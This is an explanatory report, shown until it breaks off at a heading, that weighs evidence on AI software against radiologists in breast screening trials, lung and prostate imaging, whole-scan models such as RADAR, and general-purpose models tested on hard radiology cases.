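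Beger is Global Head of AI Advocacy at GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI. Korchi runs a consulting firm, holds shares in 15 companies, including GE HealthCare, Nvidia and several imaging AI firms, advises other companies, and receives speaker fees from GE HealthCare. Agten declares no conflicts. Korchi, who has the most money in the technology, makes the most hopeful forecast for radiologists, and Agten makes the bleakest. Three people are too few to prove bias, and Beger predicts fewer jobs despite working for a company that sells AI. Still, companies can sell AI more easily to radiologists who believe it will not replace them.

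None of the three scenarios solves the problem of training radiologists, who learn partly by reading many routine scans. If software reads those scans instead, it's unclear how anyone will become expert enough for the complex cases that all three scenarios leave to people.

This debate is almost entirely about radiology. Anaesthetists have some of the protection that Agten attributes to the hands-on group, because someone has to put a tube into the windpipe, but that person need not be a doctor. American anaesthesiologists already direct up to four anaesthetics at once, so people can keep doing the physical work even if fewer of them are specialists.

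### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to seven questions:

1. In breast screening, does software find as many cancers as radiologists do, without raising more false alarms?
2. Does it stay accurate on other cancers, on whole scans with many possible findings, and in hospitals whose patients and scanners its developers never saw?
3. Does a radiologist with the software do better than either alone, or does the software mislead the radiologist as CAD sometimes did?
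4. Which examinations, if any, can software report safely with no doctor looking at the images?
5. Can a machine keep an anaesthetised patient within safe limits, and does that reduce the number of qualified people needed?
6. Will regulators, insurers and courts let a hospital rely on software's result, and who is liable when it is wrong?
7. When software saves specialists' time, do hospitals do more scans, employ fewer specialists or pay them less?

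## Machine against specialist in breast cancer screening

Breast screening is one of the easiest parts of radiology in which to compare software with doctors, because programmes X-ray every woman's breasts in the same four views, look only for signs of cancer, and can learn from cancer registries who had the disease. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Google's classifier did at least as well as British and American radiologists on stored mammograms. Researchers have since tested newer software on far more women, and some programmes have used it in live screening, where its scores affect which women doctors call back.

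### Three ways into double reading

Software can enter double reading in three ways, which save different amounts of work:

1. As an aid to a reader. Two people still read every mammogram, and the software marks suspicious spots or warns a reader who is about to clear a risky case. This saves time only if each reading gets quicker. Older computer-aided detection worked this way.
2. As an independent second reader. One person and the software each judge the mammogram, and people arbitrate. This saves one human reading per woman but adds arbitrations, because software and a person disagree more often than two people do.
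3. As triage. The software scores each mammogram first. Those with low scores go to one reader and those with high scores go to two.

Ordinary double reading of 10,000 mammograms takes 20,000 human readings. Using software as an aid leaves that number unchanged. Using it as the second reader cuts the number to 10,000, plus the extra arbitrations. Using it for triage, so that only one mammogram in ten goes to a second person, cuts the number to 11,000.

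The 44% saving in Sweden does not carry over to the United States, where clinics have one radiologist read each mammogram. Double reading with software takes roughly as much human labour as American clinics already use, and using software to choose between one reader and two would add to their work. To save labour in those clinics, software would have to make each reading faster or clear some mammograms without a radiologist. It may still help find more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean study of single reading, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls.

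Some programmes have used software to add a reading. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection of breast* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes four Hungarian sites where two radiologists read as usual, software flagged cases they had cleared, and another radiologist reviewed the flagged cases. This found 24 more cancers, a rise of 7%, and added 4–6% to the reading work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Scottish service that did the same with 10,889 women. Senior readers reviewed 1,345 flagged cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. A simulation then combined this extra check with software as the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a mammogram was normal. Human reads fell by 31% if one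 person did each extra check and by 19% if three did.

### Software against a single reader

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a later version of Google's software as an independent reader. They ran it on the mammograms of 115,973 women screened by five British services, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and compared its decisions with those of the original human readers. Some of the researchers were Google employees.

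Britain screens women every three years, and the team counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram, which was long enough to avoid favouring the human readers. Of the 2,001 women with cancer, 876 had it detected at the original screening, 336 had interval cancers, and 789 had it detected at the next screening round.

The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures look low because more than half of the cancers were found later, and many of those may have been invisible on the earlier mammogram. When Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers detected at the original screening, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%. It also flagged about a quarter of the women whose cancers were found later. Some of these flags were probably correct by chance, since the software marked the exact tumour in only 58% of the interval cancers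 it flagged.

The software's specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2% for the first reader, which was within the five-point margin for non-inferiority. But the difference amounts to about 1,000 more false alarms among the 114,000 women without cancer. The software also flagged about 208 more cancers, so there were roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. The margin was generous, because the first reader wrongly flagged 4.8% of women without cancer, and the software could have wrongly flagged twice as many and still counted as non-inferior.

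The software did best on women attending their first screening. It flagged 7.1% of them, against 11.8% for the first reader, and found at least as many cancers. Readers normally compare a mammogram with earlier ones, but these women have none, and this version of the software does not use earlier images. On later screens, the software found more cancers than the readers but also flagged more women.

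One weakness is that Kelly and colleagues replaced women under 68 who had not come back for a later mammogram, because they needed that mammogram to confirm that the women had been healthy. This probably removed some women who attend irregularly, who may be poorer than average.

### How much reading time the software saves

Kelly and colleagues then estimated the work that would remain if the software replaced one of the two readers. They counted each arbitration as five readings, because people discuss the case during arbitration and an earlier British study had timed it at 132 seconds, against 25 for a single reading.

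| | Two human readers | One reader and software |
|---|---|---|
| Screening reads | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Arbitrations, at five reads each | 38,700 | 62,040 |
| Total, in reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

Screening reads fall by 46% rather than half because the software can't process some mammograms, such as those of women with breast implants, and those still need two people to read them. Arbitrations rise by 60%, so the combined total falls by 32%.

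The size of the saving depends on how long an arbitration is assumed to take. If it took as long as ten reads, the total would fall by about 21%. If a read takes 59 seconds, the average given by De Vries and colleagues, and an arbitration still takes 132 seconds, the saving is nearer 40%. The software would stop saving time only if an arbitration took as long as about 25 reads, so the finding that it saves time is secure.

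The time saved is small, however. The software saves the equivalent of 92,633 reads for about 125,000 women. At 25 seconds each, that is about 640 hours, and at a minute each it is about 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time reader's year. The British government's announcement of its own trial, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*, suggested that success could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. On these figures, freeing hundreds of full-time posts would take tens of millions of mammograms a year, far more than Britain takes. The claim makes sense only if it means freeing a small part of the time of each of those hundreds of people.

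Some British services use specially trained radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, to read screening mammograms but not for arbitration. At such a service, software could reduce the radiographers' work while increasing the radiologists' work.

### What arbitrators do with the software's findings

Kelly and colleagues estimated that a reader paired with the software would detect 17.7% more cancers than two readers at services that arbitrate every recall. But they worked from stored records, so they could count only the cancers that would reach arbitration and could not know whether the arbitrators would agree with the software.

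Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in a companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They selected 50,000 women from two London centres, of whom 45,602 had usable records. One arm combined the original first reader's decision with the original second reader's, and the other combined it with the software's. They then applied each centre's own arbitration rule. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every case that either reader marked for recall. This produced 8,732 cases, which 22 NHS readers judged in pairs, looking at the woman's earlier mammograms where there were any.

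A strength of the design is that people arbitrated both arms afresh, so if readers are more careful or more careless in an experiment than in a clinic, this should affect both arms. Its limits are that the readers could see which cases involved software, only one of them had used such software before, and their decisions did not affect patients.

Most of the software's advantage disappeared after arbitration. Sensitivity was then 49.2% with the software and 48.0% with two human readers, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The software arm was non-inferior on both measures, but the gain in sensitivity could be due to chance.

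Arbitration dismissed most of the flags on women whose cancers were found later. Before arbitration, the first reader and the software between them flagged 32.4% of the women with interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The pattern was the same for cancers found at the next screening round. Warren and colleagues concluded that replacing the second reader with the software did not lead to earlier detection.

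The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who did have cancer, often with good reason. The researchers knew the tumour's position in 84 of these cases. In 36 the software had not marked the right place, and in another 20 it had marked the tumour along with spots that were not cancer. In 24 it had marked only the tumour, and the arbitrators still dismissed it. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, and readers may have cleared some because nothing seemed to have changed. The arbitrators also rejected about 74% of the software's false alarms, which is their main job.

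This result supports replacing the second reader but weakens the claim that doing so would detect more cancers. The software's sensitivity was ten points higher than an individual reader's, but it raised the team's by about one point, because people made the final decisions and rejected many of its correct findings.

Warren and colleagues report that reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. If each arbitration is counted as five reads, their own counts of reads and arbitrations give reductions of about 33% and 34%, close to Kelly's 32%. Arbitration rose more at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, from 891 cases to 2,158, than at the other, where it rose from 2,558 to 3,125.

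The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested this use of software in live screening. One radiologist with the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The software alone found 2% fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results were non-inferior to that of two radiologists. De Vries and colleagues report that one radiologist with the software also made 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists did.

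### When the threshold is wrong

Kelly and colleagues also connected the software to two London screening services, covering 12 sites, in the winter of 2023–24. It scored 9,266 women's mammograms as they came in, but the readers did not see its results and it did not affect anyone's care. The team had set its recall threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After about two weeks, they checked how many women the software would have recalled and reset the threshold.

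| Share of women flagged | Software | First human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, before the reset | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, after the reset | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, before the reset | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, after the reset | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the software to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, it met that target at service 1 and missed it by more than three points at service 2.

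The software still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had on the old mammograms, with an AUC of 0.98, so the problem was where the threshold had been set. Some services had newer X-ray machines by then, and in the older data the software had already flagged 10.9% of women screened on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, especially at service 2.

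A service that had already given up its second readers would have sent many more women to arbitration in those first weeks. A threshold that is too low shows up quickly in the number of recalls, but one that is too high would be harder to notice because the missed cancers would take months or years to appear. There were also more basic practical obstacles. Eight of the nine services the team interviewed ran their reading on paper, and the national computer system could not automatically record the software's result.

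### The Swedish randomised trial

The best evidence for triage is MASAI, a trial within Sweden's national screening programme. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports its results on cancer detection. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned the mammograms of 105,934 women at four sites to software triage or ordinary double reading.

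The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram in the triage group from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software gave the riskiest 1% of mammograms an extra label, and radiologists were told to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. On mammograms that scored 8 or higher, it also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were supposed to turn on these marks only after reading the images unaided.

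| | Software triage | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The triage group needed 44% fewer readings. The time saved was probably less than 44%, because the readings cut were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which radiologists read fastest. Radiologists in the triage group also found 29% more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0), with a confidence interval of 9% to 51% for the increase. The recall rate was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance, and the false-alarm rate was about the same.

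The trial tested triage, visible scores and marks on the image together, so it can't show which of these led radiologists to find more cancers. The radiologists also knew which group each mammogram was in. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not compare software alone with radiologists. Jessie Gommers, who led the final analysis, says the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

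### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

MASAI was mainly designed to check that cutting the number of readings did not let more cancers through, so its primary outcome was the interval cancer rate. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with software triage and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88.

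The trial's non-inferiority margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out a ratio of 1.20 or more. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so triage narrowly met this criterion.

Press accounts presented the ratio as a benefit. An article published by ecancer states that software-supported screening reduces cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The 12% comes from a difference of 11 cancers (82 against 93), and chance alone would often produce a gap that large between groups of this size. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as non-significant.

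The article also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive, so it is worth checking in a larger trial. MASAI is still valuable to a programme short of radiologists because it establishes that a Swedish service can remove almost half of its readings without interval cancers rising by a fifth or more, at least with experienced radiologists and the software and single make of X-ray machine used in the trial.

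### The German study and the radiologists' choices

PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, was much larger and more varied. It followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and X-ray machines from five manufacturers (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI software.

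In PRAIM, two radiologists still judged each mammogram, but either could use software that labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist using it cleared a mammogram that the software rated as highly suspicious, it showed a warning and the suspicious spot. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 such warnings, and these changes led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The study did not assign women to groups at random. A woman was in the software group if at least one of her two radiologists had submitted the report through the software's viewer, and the radiologists could choose the viewer separately for each mammogram. They could see the "normal" label in their worklist before they chose. Some radiologists used the software's viewer to read the mammograms labelled normal quickly, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, which had better tools for difficult cases, such as zooming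 in on all four images at once.

The software group therefore received too many easy mammograms and the control group too many with cancer, so the software looked worse at finding cancer than it was. The researchers learned about the habit while they were still collecting data and had to change their planned analysis.

Their adjustment, called overlap weighting, works in three steps:

1. For each mammogram, they estimated the chance that its readers would use the software's viewer, given who the readers were and whether the software had labelled the mammogram normal.
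2. They gave most weight to mammograms that could easily have gone either way. If a pair of radiologists used the software for 90% of mammograms with a given label, each of those counts for little, and each of the 10% read without it counts for a lot.
3. They compared the two weighted groups, which now had the same mix of readers and labels.

The adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women | Software | No software |
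|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The increase in detection is about 8% before adjustment and 17.6% (range 5.7% to 30.8%) after. The recall rate was about 16% higher with the software before adjustment but slightly lower after. The easy mammograms should have lowered the raw recall rate, so they can't explain why it was high. It was probably high because the radiologists who used the software most also recall more women in general.

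Eisemann and colleagues' result depends heavily on the adjustment, so they checked it in several ways. Adding the women's age, breast density and screening history to the calculation left the increase in detection at 17.6%. They also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method where there is no real intervention and should find no effect. It found a difference of 0.8%, but with a range from about −10% to +12%, so it can't rule out a moderate remaining bias. The method also can't correct for something a radiologist noticed in an image before choosing the viewer.

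PRAIM is suggestive on its own, but it is more convincing alongside MASAI, which avoided the problem by random assignment and also found more cancers in the software group without a clear rise in recalls. PRAIM in turn suggests that MASAI's result in Sweden does not depend on one product or a small group of radiologists. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after software was introduced, while recalls fell by about a fifth and reading work by a third. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from other changes over the same years.

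### Deaths, overdiagnosis and later rounds

Screening is meant to prevent deaths from breast cancer, but none of these studies has measured deaths. Finding more cancers is a reasonable substitute measure if those cancers would have done harm. Some would never have harmed the woman, and finding them, which is called overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, because some cases never spread. DCIS accounts for most of the increase in PRAIM, with 1.4 cases per 1,000 women in the software group against 0.8 in the control group. The rates of invasive cancer were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. MASAI's results are more reassuring, because 53 of its 76 extra cancers were invasive and 23 were in situ. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade,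 the kind more likely to become dangerous.

In MASAI, random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with tumours, yet by the end of follow-up there were 420 cancers in the triage group and 355 in the double-reading group. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The remaining 65 extra cancers could be partly due to chance. They could also be slow-growing cancers that double reading would have found at the next round, or they could be overdiagnosed.

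Gommers and colleagues report a sensitivity of 80.5% for software triage and 73.8% for double reading, but overdiagnosed cancers count as successful detections in both figures.

The next screening round would help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis. If the software had found real cancers early, the women in its group should have fewer cancers in that round, but if their total stayed higher round after round, overdiagnosis would be more likely. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told ecancer that studies of later rounds and of cost-effectiveness are still needed.

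### What the EDITH trial can settle

The United Kingdom has designed a larger trial, called EDITH, to compare two of the three uses of software directly with double reading. The government announced that it would include nearly 700,000 women. The trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), lists 660,000 at about 30 centres. Enrolment was due to run from May 2026 to November 2028.

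The trial randomises clinic days, so the same method applies to all women who attend a centre on a given day. One group gets ordinary double reading. In the second group, the software replaces the second reader. In the third, it sorts the mammograms by risk, and one person reads the low-risk ones while two read the others. Mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration. Each centre uses one product, which the organisers assign at random, so the results should not depend on a single company's software.

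The trial has two main outcomes:

- For cancer detection, the researchers will test whether the software is better than double reading, and they count one extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. They took that figure from MASAI's interim results.
- For recalls, they will test non-inferiority, with a margin of two extra recalls per 1,000 women. This is far stricter than the five percentage points that Kelly and colleagues allowed for specificity, which would permit about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000.

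Women whose mammograms the software can't read will still count in their assigned group, so the results should show the saving for a whole service. The researchers will also record arbitrations, reading work and costs.

EDITH should give a much clearer answer on interval cancers. If about 3 women in 1,000 develop one within three years, each group would have around 660 cases, compared with MASAI's 82 and 93. That would be just about enough to distinguish a real fall of 12% from chance. The researchers also plan to count cancers found at the next screening round, which is relevant to overdiagnosis. The registered outcomes do not include deaths.

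The trial will not show whether software can read mammograms alone, because at least one human expert will look at every image, according to the University of Warwick's page for participants, *Information for the public*. The first analysis will come before the researchers have counted the interval cancers, and women screened in November 2028 will complete three years of follow-up only in late 2031.

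## Other cancers, whole scans and unfamiliar hospitals

Among other cancers, lung and prostate come closest to the favourable conditions of breast screening, and researchers have compared software with specialists on both. Reading an abdominal CT scan is much harder to automate, because the radiologist has to notice anything wrong in any organ.

### Lung nodules on CT

Radiologists who read lung screening scans look for nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally early tumours. Software can find the nodules, judge whether one is malignant, or predict from the whole scan who will develop cancer. The best-known early result came from a prediction model by Ardila and colleagues, which reached an AUC of 0.94 and outperformed radiologists in some comparisons without earlier scans, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolving Paradigm of Lung Cancer Management*. Leaving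 out earlier scans favours the software, since radiologists use them to see whether a nodule has grown.

Software has done less well at finding nodules in ordinary hospital scans. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a test on 102 routine chest CTs containing 353 nodules or masses. Radiologists found 90.4% to 94.3% of them, and two commercial programs found 80.2% to 89.2%. The programs also raised 5.28 to 7.97 false alarms per scan, compared with 1.61 to 3.56 for the radiologists. These scans had slices 5 mm thick, whereas developers often test on thinner slices, which show small nodules more clearly. The sample is too small to rank radiologists and software in general, but it gives hospitals that still use thick slices reason to be cautious.

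Screening programmes have more control over how they scan. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* tested Siemens Healthineers software on the first scans of 990 women at high risk of lung cancer. The software's sensitivity was 86% when measured against the study's own classification. It missed or underrated 29 cases, but none was a cancer treated during the study. The researchers judged all 29 negative under newer European criteria.

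The software correctly cleared 489 scans, which the researchers count as a potential 49% cut in workload. Their figures imply that it also flagged roughly 290 scans they had classed as negative. Workload would fall by the full 49% only if no radiologist looked at the cleared scans, and a pilot of 990 women includes too few cancers to show that this is safe.

### Prostate cancer on MRI

Men with suspected prostate cancer often have an MRI before a biopsy. The radiologist scores the scan from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale, and a score of 3 or more usually leads to a biopsy. Software for this task looks for clinically significant cancer, meaning a tumour of grade group 2 or above, because many low-grade prostate cancers never need treatment.

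The main comparison is PI-CAI, an international challenge to build the best software for the task. According to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*, the software in its confirmatory study was trained on 9,207 examinations from Dutch centres, and the organisers tested it on 1,000 hidden examinations from the Netherlands and Norway. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that they had registered the protocol, which aimed to show that the software was non-inferior to a panel of radiologists. The panel's 62 radiologists read 400 of the examinations, and the reference standard was tissue analysis plus at least three years of follow-up.

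The software had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for the radiologists. When its threshold was set to match the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, it detected 6.8% more significant cancers than they did.

But those radiologists were taking part in an experiment. In *The Lancet Oncology* in 2024, Saha, Bosma and colleagues also compared the software with the reports that hospital radiologists had originally written on all 1,000 men. At the same sensitivity, the software's specificity was 68.9% and the hospital radiologists' was 69.0%, and the researchers could not confirm that the software was non-inferior to routine practice. This comparison is a better guide than the experiment to what a hospital would gain by switching to the software.

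Later studies used other products and other patients:

| Setting | Men analysed | Software AUC | Radiologist AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-CAI panel | 400 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Six British sites, stored scans | 252 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Norwegian hospital, live patients | 76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Men who all had a biopsy, stored scans | 959 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The British study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, compared the software with radiologists supported by a whole clinical team. The design favoured the radiologists, because the researchers assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy were healthy, so the radiologists' readings partly determined which diagnoses counted as correct. The researchers still judged the software non-inferior, but only because they treated a difference of 10% as acceptable.

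The Norwegian researchers avoided this problem in *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer*. They took biopsies from every area that either the software or the radiologist had flagged, so they could find cancers that only one of the two had caught. With so few men, the difference in AUC could easily be due to chance, and the researchers chose the software's threshold after seeing the results. The software also failed to process 7% of the scans.

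The radiologists and the software both have low AUCs in the last row of the table because of how the patients were selected. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* covers men whose doctors had already sent them for a biopsy, which excluded the healthy men who were easy to identify, and 86.5% of those included had significant cancer. At a PI-RADS score of 3 or more, radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, compared with 91.3% and 37.2% for the software. The software would have missed about 72 cancers, compared with about 33 for the radiologists, and raised about 21 fewer false alarms. Few urologists would accept that trade, though a lower threshold might have improved it.

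There is less evidence from routine use. *Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* reports on 1,978 consecutive examinations in which the program ProAI maintained an AUC of 0.92. Radiology workload was 32% lower, though the researchers describe this only as an association. Studies of readers using software as an aid have had mixed results. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, 61 readers judged 360 examinations more accurately with AI assistance, while *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* found no improvement among six readers of 100 patients' scans.

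*Comparative performance of AI vs radiologists in pre-biopsy mpMRI prostate cancer diagnosis* started with 6,389 records, but only three studies, with 552 patients in total, met its strict standard. Software is probably about as good as a specialist at diagnosing prostate cancer on MRI before biopsy, but no good study yet shows that it beats routine practice.

### From one finding to a whole scan

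A program that looks for one disease in one scan leaves the rest of the report to the radiologist. After ruling out prostate cancer on a pelvic MRI, the radiologist still has to check the bladder, lymph nodes and bones, recognise diseases that turn up once in a career, compare the scan with earlier ones, and answer the referring doctor's question. Radiologists also have to interpret what they see in light of the patient's symptoms and history, because the same shadow in the lung may suggest pneumonia in a patient with a fever and cancer in a smoker who is losing weight.

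If a hospital bought many such programs to cover the whole scan, false alarms would add up, because each program could wrongly flag a healthy patient.

In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, three programs were non-inferior to human first readers at detecting suspected lung cancer, and all had higher detection rates. However, they raised 650 to 1,470 false alarms per 10,000 X-rays, compared with 20 for the human readers, and that was for only one type of finding. If a hospital ran 20 programs for 20 different findings, each with the lowest false-alarm rate of the three, it would get an average of 1.3 false alarms per X-ray.

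The chance that a normal scan triggers at least one false alarm is 1 − sⁿ, where s is the specificity of each program and n is the number of programs:

| Programs | 95% specificity | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 146 | over 99.9% | 77% | 14% |

The formula assumes that the programs make their mistakes independently. In practice, several would probably make mistakes on the same blurred or unusual scans, so fewer normal scans would have a false alarm than the formula predicts. Either way, fifty programs with 95% specificity would raise an average of 2.5 false alarms per normal scan.

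To keep the overall specificity at 95%, each of the 50 programs would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Developers can reach that by raising the thresholds, but then the programs miss more disease. This trade-off is worst for rare conditions. If one patient in 10,000 has a disease, a program with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises about 100 false alarms for each case it finds, and a busy radiologist would soon ignore it.

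Radiologists avoid the problem by weighing all the findings together. A doctor who sees a dense spot in the liver decides which explanation fits best, rather than asking 50 separate questions about it.

### One model for the whole abdomen

Developers have started to replace collections of narrow tools with single models. On 18 September 2026, DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research arm, and a Zhejiang University hospital published a model called RADAR in *Science*. It covers 146 conditions in 18 abdominal organs. DAMO has said that a model for one disease usually takes two years to train. At that rate, one team would need nearly three centuries to cover all 146 conditions.

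RADAR was trained on about 400,000 contrast CT examinations and radiologists' reports on them, so nobody had to outline each tumour by hand. Earlier models trained this way tended to miss small abnormalities among large amounts of normal tissue. RADAR first locates each organ, then matches it with the sentences about that organ in the report. To check a new scan, it measures whether the organ's image is closer to a description of the disease or to a description of its absence.

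According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, RADAR's average performance in judging the CT scans of 300 patients was better than that of 23 of 26 radiologists from 14 institutions. The other three, all senior, did slightly better. RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on nearly 40,000 real examinations. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 0.895 at eight outside centres and 0.904 for 17 emergency conditions in 27,267 emergency scans.

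This result weakens the argument that software can only look for one thing at a time, one of the main reasons Mousa gave in 2025 for expecting radiologists to stay. But the reader test did not cover everything radiologists do, and they normally also have the patient's symptoms, history and blood tests. The 146 answers were separate yes-or-no judgements, so the arithmetic of false alarms still applies to them, whereas identifying a tumour requires choosing between diagnoses.

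Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) tested that choice in *Generalist CT Foundation Models for Liver Tumor Differentiation*. They ran RADAR on scans of 517 patients with known liver tumours, of whom 421 had cancer and 96 had a haemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels. They took the highest of RADAR's four liver tumour scores as its diagnosis, which was right in 54.4% of cases. RADAR labelled 129 of the cancers (31%) as haemangiomas, a mistake that could delay treatment.

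The errors arose mostly because RADAR scores each finding separately, so a score of 0.6 for cancer can't be compared directly with a score of 0.7 for haemangioma. Yamagishi and colleagues left RADAR unchanged and trained a simple classifier on the numbers it computes internally for the liver. With all four phases of the scan, which show the liver before and after the contrast dye arrives, accuracy rose to 79.9% and only five cancers were labelled as haemangiomas. RADAR's internal numbers contained most of the information needed, but its ordinary scores did not use it.

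Merlin, an American model for abdominal CT, shows the same gap. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) reports that Merlin beat a range of similar automated tools. But when Yamagishi and colleagues used its diagnosis codes to sort the 421 cancers into three types, it was right 45.6% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "metastasis" (52%).

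### General-purpose models on difficult cases

Models such as GPT and Gemini, trained on text and images of every kind, can also suggest a diagnosis from a scan. CRASH Lab, a research group at Ashoka University in India, tests them with a set of hard cases called Radiology's Last Exam. In September 2025, radiologists got 83% of the first version's 50 cases right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%, as *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reports. Two months later, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 51% right on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

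The second version has 200 cases and asks for a confidence rating with each answer, to measure whether a model's confidence is justified. A confident answer earns full marks if correct and loses as many if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* gives the results for 16 models. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and Claude Fable 5 came closest with 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro was the best model and nearly matched the radiologists.

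The two rankings differ because of confident mistakes. A confident correct diagnosis earns 10 points, a confident wrong one loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is always confident and gets 110 cases right and 90 wrong scores 200. If it answered "I don't know" to 60 of those 90, it would score 800 with no more correct diagnoses. It would also be far more useful to a hospital, because a radiologist could read the cases it declined. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at declining cases in this way.

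Other tests show that the models' weakness is in reading the images. *ABRA* (2026) tested how well models operate the image viewer that radiologists use. When given the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked them correctly on every task and GPT-5.4 did so on 98%. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, these two succeeded on 2% and 3% of tasks respectively, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded on 25%.

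Newer models have not closed this gap in every field. Dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 200 skin lesions with biopsy results (*A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, 2026). Both gave the right diagnosis in about 42% of cases. An image classifier from 2015 got 62% after about 20 minutes of extra training on skin images. In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven systems passed between 16% and 25% of 32 difficult real cases. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 16%.

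All of these tests use selected cases, often chosen for being hard, so their scores understate how well the models would do on an ordinary day's scans. The scores are a better measure of progress than of everyday performance. In the first version of Radiology's Last Exam, the best model's accuracy rose from 30% to 51% in two months, so it would be rash to plan a career on the assumption that the remaining gap in accuracy will last.

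### Software that drafts the report

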